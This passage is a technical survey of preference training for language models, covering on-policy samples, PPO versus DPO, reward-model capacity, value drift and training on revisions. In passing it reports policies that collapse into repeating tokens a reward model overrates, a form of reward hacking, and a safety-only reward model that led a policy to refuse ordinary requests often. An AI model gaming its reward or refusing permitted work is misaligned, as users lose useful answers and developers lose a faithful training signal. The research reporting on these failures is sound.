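Training Llama-3 on its own answers brought three times the gain of training it on the stored ones. Zephyr gained only 0.4 times as much from its own answers as from the stored ones. Phi-2 and Qwen got worse when trained on their own answers, and Pythia got worse with either kind.

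The ranking reversed for Zephyr after a first round on stored answers. A second round on its own answers raised the win rate from 20.8% to 33.3%, while a second round on stored answers raised it to only 23.8%. Using its own answers in both rounds gave 19.2%. Llama-3, which was already a capable chat model, did best with its own answers in both rounds, at 44.5%.

Sun and colleagues describe this as two stages of training. A weak model first needs varied answers to learn what the judge prefers, then benefits more from high-quality answers near its own level. To separate the effect of quality from that of authorship, they also trained Zephyr on answers by Llama-3, which were better but less varied than the stored ones. Llama-3's answers added 5.4 points in the first round, compared with 12.7 from the stored answers. After a first round on stored answers, Llama-3's answers added 8.6 points, compared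 with 3.0 from more stored answers and 12.5 from Zephyr's own.

The last column of the table gives a quick way to choose a source. For each prompt, the judge compares each of two answers from one source with each of two from the other, and the source that wins more often is used for training. This rule picked the better source in most of the experiments. It failed for Zephyr after one round of training on its own answers, when it favoured a second such round but the stored answers worked better. Switching sources can also make results worse. When Llama-3 was trained on stored answers and then on its own, its result fell to 12.7% with SLiC-HF, another loss that learns from pairs, but rose to 40.6% with DPO.

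These results are consistent with the earlier ones. UltraFeedback includes answers from much stronger models, so Zephyr and Phi-2 trained on kinds of answers they would rarely produce themselves. Tang and colleagues' starting model, by contrast, had already trained on all of its stored answers before preference training began, so it had less to learn from them.

### Own answers, written once

The model being trained can generate the answers once, before training, without generating new ones as it learns. In *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026), two multilingual models, EuroLLM-9B and aya-3B, wrote 64 answers to each prompt before training, and a reward model trained on English preferences scored them. In each pair, the winner was the top-scored answer and the loser was the one whose score was closest to two standard deviations below the average. DPO on these pairs matched or improved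 the models' scores on most benchmarks across seven European languages, though the gains were usually only about a point.

Training EuroLLM on aya-3B's answers worked less well, with gains of at most 1.7 points and several small drops. Zhang, Basirat and Elliott conclude that which model wrote the answers matters more than how good they are. But aya-3B is also the weaker model on these benchmarks, so the quality of its answers could also explain the result. Imitating only the top-scored answers lowered aya-3B's results in all seven languages, even though the model had written them. The learning rate for imitation was 40 times that for DPO, so the choice of loss function may not be the only cause.

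Zhang, Basirat and Elliott also compared offline with online DPO. On Danish benchmarks, offline DPO improved EuroLLM by about 0.6 points, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the starting model. They suggest that online training amplifies the reward model's biases, because the policy keeps adapting to its scores. This is possible, but the online run drew only 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, and the difference in scores is small. They call the result suggestive. It is weak evidence against online training in general, but it shows that one batch of the model's own answers can sometimes be enough.

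### When fresh samples are worth generating

The judge has to stay accurate on the new answers the policy produces as it trains. In Tang and colleagues' online runs, the learned preference model became less accurate as the policy drifted from the stored pairs, which helps explain why win rates eventually fell. An exact check stays accurate however far the policy moves, so continued sampling is safest in tasks that allow one, such as mathematics. With a learned judge, it makes sense to stop training or update the judge when its scores keep rising but an independent evaluation stops improving.

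The policy's own answers also have to be good enough to learn from. If the judge usually prefers answers from a stronger source, as it did for Zephyr, a round of training on those answers should come first. Once the judge prefers the policy's own answers about as often, fresh samples from the policy become the better choice. Fresh samples help least when the starting model already writes the best kind of answer often, as in Tajwar and colleagues' Mode Length task, or when the task is so short that writing an answer is barely harder than judging one.

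It is rarely necessary to generate new answers at every update. For an 8-billion-parameter model, generating them every 100 updates was enough on mathematics, and every 5 or 10 updates gave most of the benefit on everyday requests. The safe interval depends on how quickly the model changes, so new answers are needed more often with a higher learning rate or a smaller set of prompts.

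## When does PPO outperform DPO?

In early 2024, commercial systems such as ChatGPT used PPO, while models trained with DPO often led academic benchmarks. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) studied this contrast and concluded that well-tuned PPO is the better method. The paper includes a theorem about what the DPO loss allows, comparisons of the two methods on dialogue, safety and programming, and a study of the settings PPO needs.

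### What the DPO loss permits

The theorem compares the policies that PPO and DPO can produce from the same preferences if training is perfect. Any policy that PPO reaches through the best-fitting reward model also minimises the DPO loss, which follows from the algebra used to derive DPO. But some policies that minimise the DPO loss cannot be reached by PPO through that reward model, as an example with three answers, A, B and C, shows. The preference data contain a single pair, in which A beats B, so C is never compared with either.

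| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| One policy that minimises the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
| PPO's ideal policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Since the reference model gives A and B the same probability, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1+(b/a)^\beta\big)$, where $a$ and $b$ are the policy's probabilities of A and B. This loss is zero whenever $b$ is zero, even if $a$ is only 10% and C gets the rest. PPO's optimal policy only rescales the reference probabilities, so it gives zero probability to any answer the reference model gives zero probability.

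The example shows which policies the loss permits, but not which one training reaches. Suppose the reference model gives C 1% and splits the rest evenly between A and B, and each answer has its own adjustable score. A DPO step raises A's score, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's unchanged. After A's score has risen by 3 and B's has fallen by 3, the probabilities are 99.7%, 0.2% and 0.1%. C has become less likely, and training is moving toward the same policy as PPO. C can gain probability here only if the answers share weights, as "Yes" did in the earlier example with "No" and "Never".

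PPO is also less protected than the table suggests, because a language model almost never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference model gives C a probability of 1%, $\beta=0.1$, and the reward model mistakenly scores C 0.61 higher than A, with B far below both. PPO's ideal policy then writes C 90% of the time, and the data contain no comparison that would correct the mistake. By the equivalence argument given earlier, PPO and DPO permit exactly the same policies if every answer has a nonzero probability under the reference model and the reward model can represent any set of scores.

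Experiments are therefore needed to show whether training drifts towards answers that the preference data does not cover. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible answers. Both DPO and the learned reward model overrated some of the uncovered answers. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 11% to 23%, while PPO kept such answers unlikely.

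### Dialogue and safety

The dialogue experiments trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, a set of about 170,000 human comparisons of assistant answers. A separate reward model, not used in training, scored the results. Supervised fine-tuning scored 0.532, DPO 0.611, iterative DPO 0.678 and PPO 0.718. In each round of iterative DPO, the model writes new answers, a learned reward model ranks them, and the latest model becomes the reference. Iterative DPO closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO.

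Xu and colleagues say the KL penalty makes PPO resistant to unfamiliar answers. But the penalty explains little of PPO's lead here, since PPO still scored 0.705 without it.

Direct comparisons were less decisive. GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts and preferred PPO's 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. Human raters preferred PPO's answers 45% of the time and DPO's 29% of the time.

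The safety results were much more lopsided. In SafeRLHF, each pair of answers carries separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful answer if both were safe, and otherwise the safer one. They started from Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned either on general instructions alone or also on the dataset's safe answers. Helpfulness in the table is relative to Beaver, a model released with the dataset:

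| Starting model | Further training | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions only | None | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| General instructions only | DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| General instructions only | PPO | 99.5% | +1.69 |
| Also safe answers | DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also safe answers | DPO without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | +2.46 |
| Also safe answers | DPO without pairs of two unsafe or two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
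| Also safe answers | Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Also safe answers | Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Also safe answers | Iterative DPO, round 3 | 99.9% | −3.26 |
| Also safe answers | Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| Also safe answers | PPO | 99.6% | +4.47 |

DPO did badly when the starting model had never trained on answers like those in the preference pairs. Fine-tuning the model on the safe answers first raised DPO's safety rate by 16 percentage points, while PPO hardly needed this step. Removing pairs in which both answers were unsafe improved DPO further, which makes sense because each such pair trains the model to prefer one unsafe answer to another.

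Training on fresh samples made iterative DPO as safe as PPO by the second round. Its helpfulness barely changed over four rounds, though, and ended 7.4 points below that of PPO from the same starting model.

PPO was also sensitive to the choice of pairs, because its reward model learned from them. When Xu and colleagues removed the pairs of two unsafe answers, PPO's safety rate fell from 99.5% to 92.6%, while helpfulness rose to +5.88. When they also removed the pairs of two safe answers, helpfulness dropped to −8.04. The reward model learned only about safety from the remaining pairs, and refusing is always safe, so the policy often declined to answer.

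### Code

Programming gave PPO its largest lead. APPS and CodeContests are collections of competition problems with test cases, so running a program gives a nearly exact judgement. PPO received a reward of 10 for a program that passed every test and 0 otherwise. The results for the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama were:

| Training | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
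|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | – | – | – | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

The APPS figures count a problem as solved if any of five programs is correct. On CodeContests, the model generated 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public tests and submitted ten to the hidden ones. PPO's advantage grew with model size. At 7 billion parameters, PPO solved 29.4% of introductory APPS problems, compared with 30.0% for supervised fine-tuning.

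After one pass through the CodeContests data, the DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. Its training pairs were correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, none written by the model itself. This resembles likelihood displacement, although Xu and colleagues did not measure the probabilities. A test on APPS with the 13-billion-parameter model also points to a mismatch between the model and the data. DPO averaged 0.24% starting from the pretrained model and 12.8% starting from the fine-tuned one. PPO averaged 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively.

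Xu and colleagues did not treat the two methods equally. They trained PPO for 16 passes over the programming problems and kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. They trained DPO for one pass, because it was already making the model worse. They tried several batch sizes for DPO but report only one learning rate. PPO also tested new programs throughout training. Iterative DPO generated five per problem and used a stored solution as the preferred answer whenever all five failed, so it learned less from the tests.

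Later work shows that DPO can learn from an exact judge. In the mathematics experiments by Xiong and colleagues, iterative DPO more than doubled the starting model's accuracy and finished 3.7 points behind PPO. The zero on CodeContests shows the risk of using one untuned recipe to train a model on programs it didn't write, but it is weak evidence about the DPO loss in general.

### How badly untuned PPO can do

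Xu and colleagues began with a basic version of PPO and added three changes one after another. The CodeContests column here shows how often at least one of 1,000 programs was correct:

| Training | Dialogue score | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO, batches of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
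| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

On introductory coding problems, basic PPO scored less than half as high as the supervised model. On dialogue, it scored 0.706, well above DPO. The risk from poor settings therefore depends heavily on the task, and was greatest where good answers were rare.

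Advantage normalisation subtracts the batch's average advantage from each advantage and divides the result by the standard deviation, which keeps updates at a steady size. It brought PPO's performance back to about that of the supervised model on introductory problems.

Larger batches, such as the 512 used in the standard setup, matter when few answers succeed. If 2% of programs pass, a batch of 512 contains about ten successes on average, while a batch of 64 contains one or two, and 27% of batches that size contain none.

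The last change makes the reference model's weights a moving average of the policy's, so the reference model slowly follows the policy. The KL penalty then no longer pulls the policy back towards its original behaviour. This is fairly safe when the reward comes from test cases. With a learned reward model, it weakens a safeguard, and the gain on dialogue was only 0.002.

### A smaller lead on matched data

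Ivison and colleagues, also in 2024, tried to make the comparison fairer. They started from the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model, trained it with DPO or PPO on each of five preference datasets, and gave PPO a reward model trained on the same data. PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was ahead by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but behind by 2.5 in truthfulness.

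Better preference data mattered more than the choice of method, improving instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8 points. Across 14 datasets, the best results came from varied synthetic data in which a judge had rated separate aspects of each answer. Correctly identifying the better answer in each pair mattered more than the quality of the answers.

Ivison and colleagues also replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. Mathematics scores rose by up to 5 points, but other abilities hardly improved, even though the larger reward model was clearly better at ranking answers in direct tests. PPO can benefit from a better reward model, but developers can't assume that a higher score on a reward-model benchmark will produce a better chatbot.

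### What PPO–DPO comparisons mix together

PPO and offline DPO differ in several ways, any of which could explain why PPO does better in a comparison. PPO trains on new answers, while offline DPO trains on stored ones. PPO also uses a different loss and a separate reward model, and the two methods need different amounts of tuning and computation.

Fresh samples account for much of PPO's advantage over offline DPO. In Xu and colleagues' own experiments, iterative DPO closed most of the gap on dialogue. When Lanchantin and colleagues refreshed the samples often and used the same judge for both methods, online DPO roughly matched GRPO. Tajwar and colleagues found online DPO ahead of PPO on two of their three length tasks. The large gaps between PPO and offline DPO are therefore poor evidence that PPO's loss is better, though these results don't show that the two losses are interchangeable.

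How much each method is tuned can affect which one scores higher. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a later model in the Tülu series, compares DPO with lightly tuned PPO. PPO's average score was slightly lower, though the developers thought more tuning or computation might well raise it. PPO also took about 14 times as many machine-hours, so they used DPO for general preferences and kept PPO mainly for tasks whose answers a program could check.

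A comparison with poorly tuned DPO is just as misleading. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al.) tuned offline DPO at length for summarisation and reported much higher win rates than earlier work had. This narrowed the gap, but training on the model's own summaries still performed better.

The reward model alone can determine whether PPO outperforms DPO. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) describes PPO runs that collapsed into repeating high-reward tokens when the reward model had overfitted its training data. The researchers trained reward models for one, two and three passes over the data and used the one-pass model, which agreed with 72.1% of held-out preferences.

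An overconfident reward model is dangerous because the ideal policy depends on the score divided by $\beta$. Tripling every difference in score has the same effect as cutting $\beta$ to a third. Suppose two answers are equally likely at first and their scores differ by 0.2. At $\beta=0.1$, the ideal policy makes the higher-scoring one 7.4 times as likely as the other. If overfitting increases the difference to 0.6, the ratio becomes 403, even though the ranking and the KL coefficient $\beta$ are unchanged.

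### Which model is the weaker one?

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analyse the role of the reward model more formally. They assume unlimited data and perfect training, and ask what happens when a network is too limited to represent what it should learn. Their results cover any method that trains a reward model and then finds the best available policy for it, which is what PPO attempts:

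| | Reward model can represent the true scores | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the ideal policy | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | Reward-model route at least as good | Either can win |

When the policy model is too limited to represent the optimal policy but the reward model is accurate, reinforcement learning maximizes the expected score after the KL penalty. DPO instead fits the preferences between pairs, which can produce a worse policy. Fresh samples do not always fix this, since Shi and colleagues construct a case in which online DPO is no better than offline DPO. If the reward model is limited instead, its errors pass into the policy, and DPO avoids them by learning from the preferences directly.

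The experiments testing these predictions used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, with an existing harmlessness model as the source of true scores. Freezing the first half of the policy's layers weakened it, and training only the reward model's last block and output layer weakened that model. When the policy was weak and the reward model was accurate, training against the reward model beat online DPO. DPO did better when the reward model was weak and the policy was fully trainable. It also did better when both were weak, probably because the reward model was the weaker of the two.

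When data is limited, a reward model can also be easier to learn than a policy, even if both networks could represent the right answer. Shi and colleagues study a two-word task in which only $k$ of $d$ features of the first word affect its reward. With $n$ preferences, a reward model fitted to use few features has an error of roughly $k\log d/n$, while DPO's is at least on the order of $d/n$. For $k=10$ and $d=1{,}000$, these are about $69/n$ and $1{,}000/n$, ignoring constant factors. DPO needs more data because the policy has to choose the first word according to what may follow it, which brings in features that have no effect on the reward.

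In their experiments, with between 1,000 and 9,000 preferences, the explicit reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit one as the data became scarcer. The models were small and the mathematical task was artificial, so the effects may differ in size on modern systems. Swamy and colleagues measured an effect in the same direction on summaries.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

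*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares many methods using one codebase, one optimiser and the Qwen 2.5 family of models. It has no PPO results, but it compares offline DPO with SGRPO, a version of GRPO that samples online and has no KL penalty. The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

With 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 58.0% on GSM8K, the training task, compared with 54.4% for supervised fine-tuning and 49.1% for DPO. On MATH, a related but harder dataset not used in training, SGRPO's lead over DPO nearly disappeared, at 26.6% to 26.5%. In the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored slightly higher than SGRPO on GSM8K, at 34.0% to 32.5%.

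Some of these differences reflect how the models format their answers. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when answers had to follow a set format and 62.9% under a more flexible marking scheme. Li also gave every method the same learning rate, which may suit some methods better than others. Li didn't run online methods at 3 and 7 billion parameters because they were too expensive, so the study can't show whether SGRPO's lead would have lasted at those sizes.

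Li also tested 19 variants of DPO at 1.5 billion parameters, mostly with their published settings. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO after correcting for multiple comparisons. Changing the source of the answers seems a more promising way to catch up with online training than changing the offline loss.

The starting model can reverse the ranking. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) includes a test on HH-RLHF of DPO and of training directly against a reward. The table shows how often each trained model beat the original chat model, leaving out ties:

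| Starting model | DPO | Direct reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original chat model | 46.9% | 72.4% |
| Qwen, after further supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 73.8% |
| Gemma, original chat model | 47.1% | 68.4% |
| Gemma, after further supervised fine-tuning | 54.2% | 75.9% |

When supervised fine-tuning came first, DPO scored higher than direct reward on Qwen but not on Gemma. The extra fine-tuning helped DPO far more than direct reward on Qwen, while both methods gained between 7 and 8 points on Gemma. Xu and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning first raised DPO's safety rate more than PPO's. On Qwen, however, DPO added only 3 points to the 79.0% that supervised fine-tuning reached alone. These rates compare each model with the original, not with the other method's model, and up to 63% of the comparisons were ties.

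### Differences in the values that models express

Two methods with similar benchmark scores can still produce models with different opinions. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models on 550 questions across 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing. The study repeated this test at many points in training to see when a model's stance changed.

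Supervised fine-tuning set most of the models' stances, usually early. Later training on UltraFeedback or HH-RLHF changed them much less, because the two answers in a pair expressed similar views and differed mostly in style. Bhatia and colleagues call these later changes minimal, but on climate change, PPO with UltraFeedback raised the share of supporting answers by 20 percentage points, while DPO raised the supporting share by 1 point and the opposing share by 10.

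To test each method on preferences that do carry a clear value, they built 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. They then trained models to prefer one side or the other. When Llama-3-3B was trained to prefer support on immigration, DPO raised the share of supporting answers by 53 points, while PPO left it unchanged. When the model was trained to prefer opposition, PPO lowered that share by only 2 points. When a model rarely took the preferred stance, DPO moved it only part of the way there.

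Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did let PPO move further. But DPO is derived from the same penalised objective, so the contrast may partly reflect how strongly each run applied the penalty. They also report that a smaller $\beta$ kept DPO closer to the reference model. The DPO loss implies the opposite for a fully trained model, because with a smaller $\beta$ a given preference calls for a larger change in the ratio of probabilities. The experiment is good evidence that standard recipes can affect a model's opinions very differently, but weaker evidence that PPO always preserves them.

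PPO's conservative behaviour is useful when preferences about style might bring in unwanted opinions, but it is a drawback when training is meant to change the model's stance.

### Conditions that favour each method

The table applies to offline DPO unless it mentions fresh samples.

| Condition | Better choice | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tests can judge each new program, and the developers can tune PPO | PPO | Xu and colleagues on APPS and CodeContests |
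| The stored answers are unlike anything the starting model writes | PPO, or supervised fine-tuning on good answers before DPO | Xu and colleagues on safety and code |
| The reward model is accurate but the policy is limited | PPO | Shi and colleagues, with small models |
| Preferences are scarce but follow a simple rule | PPO | Shi and colleagues |
| The reward model is weak or overconfident | DPO | Shi and colleagues; *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* |
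| There is little time or computation for tuning | DPO | *Tulu 3*; Xu and colleagues' basic PPO on code |
| Truthfulness matters more than coding or safety | DPO, by a small margin | Ivison and colleagues |
| Training should change the stance a model takes | DPO | Bhatia and colleagues |
| Training should leave the model's stances alone | PPO with a strong KL penalty | Bhatia and colleagues |
| Both methods use the same judge and frequent fresh samples | No clear difference | Lanchantin and colleagues, with GRPO in place of PPO |
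| The goal is a good average over many abilities | No clear difference | Ivison and colleagues; *Tulu 3* |
| The model will face tasks unlike those in training | No clear difference | Li, with SGRPO in place of PPO |

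## What changes when the better answer is a revision?

Best-of-n returns an answer that the model wrote from the prompt alone, so the model can already write it, though perhaps rarely. The model writes a revision from a longer prompt that also contains a first draft and a critique of it. Given only the original prompt, the same model may almost never write the revised text.

In an example from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model's draft recommends an app. Asked to critique this draft for harm, the model writes that hacking the wifi invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Asked to revise the draft, it advises against the idea and mentions possible legal trouble. The training example contains only the user's request and the revision, because future users won't supply a draft and a critique.

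For a prompt $x$, draft $y_0$, critique $c$ and revision $y_1$, the ratio

$$W=\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_1\mid x,y_0,c)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi(y_{1,t}\mid x,y_{1,<t})}{\pi(y_{1,t}\mid x,y_0,c,y_{1,<t})}$$

measures how likely the revision is without the draft and critique, compared with how likely it is with them. Small differences multiply. If each of 200 tokens is 10% less likely without the critique, the whole revision is $0.9^{200}$, or about $7\times10^{-10}$, times as likely. The difference can also sit in a few tokens. In the wifi example, the model might open with a warning 40% of the time after reading the critique and 0.1% of the time from the request alone, then continue in much the same way in both cases.

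### What each method can take from a revision

Imitation has to make the revision's unlikely tokens likely. If each token has its own adjustable score, one imitation step of size 1 raises the score of a token with probability 0.1% by 0.999, and that of a token with probability 95% by 0.05. Most of the update therefore goes to the places where the critique changed the answer. This is useful if the prompt contains enough information to justify the change. If the critique supplied a fact missing from the prompt, such as the date of a user's meeting, imitation trains the model to make up such facts.

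DPO can use the revision as the preferred answer and the draft as the rejected one. Both answers have the same tokens in the same context up to the first word that differs, so those terms cancel in the loss. Training therefore focuses on the correction, whereas two separately written answers differ in many irrelevant ways. The draft is on-policy, but the revision may not be. Very similar pairs also risk likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less probable during training.

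Standard PPO trains only on the policy's own answers, so it can't learn directly from the revision's wording. Draft–revision pairs can help train the reward model, but a policy that opens with a warning 0.1% of the time needs about 1,000 samples to produce one that the reward model can reward. Treating the revision as one of PPO's own samples doesn't solve this. The ratio for the opening token would be 0.001/0.4, or 0.0025, and PPO multiplies that token's update by the ratio, so the probability of the token that matters most would hardly change.

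### Imitating revisions

Constitutional AI uses imitation, then reinforcement learning. In the first stage, a helpful but often harmful model answered 182,831 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, then critiqued and revised each answer four times. For each revision, Bai and colleagues drew one of 16 written principles at random. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

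In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two new answers to each harmful prompt, and another model chose the better one according to a principle. These choices, along with human preferences about helpfulness, were used to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. This stage didn't use the revisions directly, but training on them had given the fine-tuned model a better starting point. It had already learned to explain its objections, so it produced answers with explanations often enough for the reward model to reinforce them.

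Crowdworkers judged the 52-billion-parameter model after each stage. Imitation alone made it less harmful than a model trained only for helpfulness, but more harmful than one trained with human preferences for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Reinforcement learning then made it less harmful than either. Bai and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning without the imitation stage, and reinforcement learning also used new preference data, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the training method.

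Writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful, but large models did nearly as well when asked to revise directly. Many critiques were inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were still generally better than the drafts.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, tested imitation on summaries of Reddit posts. People wrote feedback on 5,000 summaries by an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. That model then wrote five refinements of each summary and picked the one that best followed the feedback. A 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model learned to imitate the chosen refinements. Human evaluators compared the results with summaries written by people:

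| Method | Win rate against human summaries |
|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, no further training | 22.5% |
| Imitating its first drafts | 27.3% |
| Imitating human summaries | 28.9% |
| Imitating refinements | 31.3% |
| Imitating refinements, then best-of-64 | 50.8% |

The standard errors are between 1.6 and 1.9 points, so the lead over imitating human summaries is uncertain. Best-of-64 from the instruction-tuned model, using a reward model trained on human comparisons, also beat every model that relied on imitation alone. But it needed 64 samples for every summary, and Scheurer and colleagues did not train a model on the selected samples, so the comparison can't show whether selected samples or revisions make better training data. The last row, which comes from a separate evaluation, does suggest that the benefits of selection and revision can add up.

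Imitating refinements also changed the model more than imitating human summaries did, as measured by KL divergence in either direction. Scheurer and colleagues had expected the opposite because the refinements were easier for GPT-3 to predict. The refinements may have caused more change because a single model wrote them in a consistent style, which another model can adopt more completely.

### Why a close pair can help DPO

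The advantage of pairing an answer with its revision is clearest in two artificial tasks from *SPaR* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In one, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, in uppercase or lowercase. Every losing answer was in lowercase and had the wrong count. When the winning answers were in uppercase, DPO quickly taught the model to use capitals, but the model learned to count less well than when the winners were also in lowercase. In the other task, a story had to begin and end with given sentences. Training improved the model when both answers in a pair told the same story, but made it worse when they told different stories.

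For realistic instructions, Cheng and colleagues had a refiner model search through several revisions until it judged one correct. They then used DPO to train Llama-3-8B on the failed drafts and successful revisions over three rounds. When they removed the refinement data, the share of prompts whose instructions the model followed completely fell from 78.0% to 75.4% on IFEval, a benchmark with automatic checks. The average on FollowBench, which has more subjective instructions, fell from 68.8% to 65.7%. The gains from the refinement data came with a modest increase in text similarity within pairs, from 0.85 for separately sampled pairs to 0.90 for revision pairs.

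Real users also write critiques, usually without intending to train anything. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, found that 26.5% of user messages in a large collection of ChatGPT conversations asked for another attempt and gave some feedback. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rewrite its answers in light of these messages, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrites to the originals. A comparison run followed the same procedure, but the model wrote its new answers without seeing the original or the feedback:

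| Training | Real user conversations | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| DPO with answers rewritten from scratch | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| DPO with revisions guided by users | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

Guided revisions helped most on conversations like those that supplied the feedback. On the two general benchmarks, new answers written from scratch did almost as well. In both kinds of evaluation, DPO beat training the model to imitate the same preferred revisions, which is direct evidence that learning from the rejected draft helps.

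Most of the gain depended on filtering. Jin, Xu and colleagues kept a rewrite only if a reward model scored it above the original, and removed pairs of low overall quality. Without these filters, the improvement on user conversations was 2.5 points instead of about 20. Users' feedback is sometimes harmful or contradicts their earlier requests, and a revision that follows it can be worse than the original.

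### The loss matters as well as the pair

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, compared revisions with other sources of preferred answers. They used the same 32,000 prompts throughout and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 18 passes over each dataset. GPT-4-turbo served as the judge, the reviser or the author of the better answer. The table gives the largest gain at any of 18 checkpoints on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark with known answers, using its June and August 2024 versions:

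| Winner and loser | DPO, June / August | APO-zero, June / August | Imitation, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers by the model, ranked by GPT-4-turbo | +4.00 / +5.20 | +4.65 / +5.35 | +4.20 |
| GPT-4-turbo's revision and the model's draft | +0.55 / +5.05 | +7.65 / +5.95 | +2.70 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer and the model's answer | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / −4.85 | +5.05 |

(The table omits imitation's June results because the published figures are identical for the first two datasets, which suggests a copying error.)

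GPT-4-turbo wrote the winners in both the second and third rows, but DPO made the model worse when the winner was a separate answer rather than a revision of the draft. Revising the draft kept many of its words, which removed much of the irrelevant difference between winner and loser. Imitation, by contrast, gained more in August from GPT-4-turbo's own answers than from its revisions. Imitation doesn't compare two answers, so it doesn't benefit from their similarity, and a revision may keep some of the draft's weaknesses.

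Revision pairs did not beat ordinary judged pairs under DPO. They did so only with the APO-zero loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l)$$

Here $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ are DPO's implicit scores for the winner and loser. The first term can fall only if the winner becomes more likely than it was under the reference model. DPO tended to lower both implicit scores after the first part of training, which is a poor outcome when the winner is better than anything the model usually writes. APO-down, a variant designed to lower both implicit scores, reduced the model's score at every checkpoint on revision pairs, which supports this explanation.

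The advantage of revisions was less consistent than the best result suggests. Choosing the best checkpoint on the benchmark itself inflates every gain, and revisions' lead over judged pairs shrank from 3.0 points in June to 0.6 in August. On AlpacaEval, judged pairs did slightly better. GPT-4-turbo also had more knowledge than the model it was correcting, so D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results may not carry over to a model that revises its own outputs.

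### Training a model to correct itself

A developer may instead want the model to keep revising after training. The draft then stays in the prompt when people use the model, so the revision is no longer unlikely text. But training changes the mistakes the model makes, so its new drafts may differ from the ones it learned to revise.

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems and then try again, without telling it whether the first attempt was right. They tried imitating the model's successful corrections, and also imitating artificial corrections that paired a wrong solution with a right one. The last two columns give shares of all problems:

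| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Imitating successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of correct attempts | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Imitating artificial corrections | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus pairs of correct attempts | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
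| SCoRe, their online method | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

A model trained only on wrong drafts learns to change correct ones too. Adding correct drafts to the training data reduced this problem, but the model then made few useful corrections, and in one case none.

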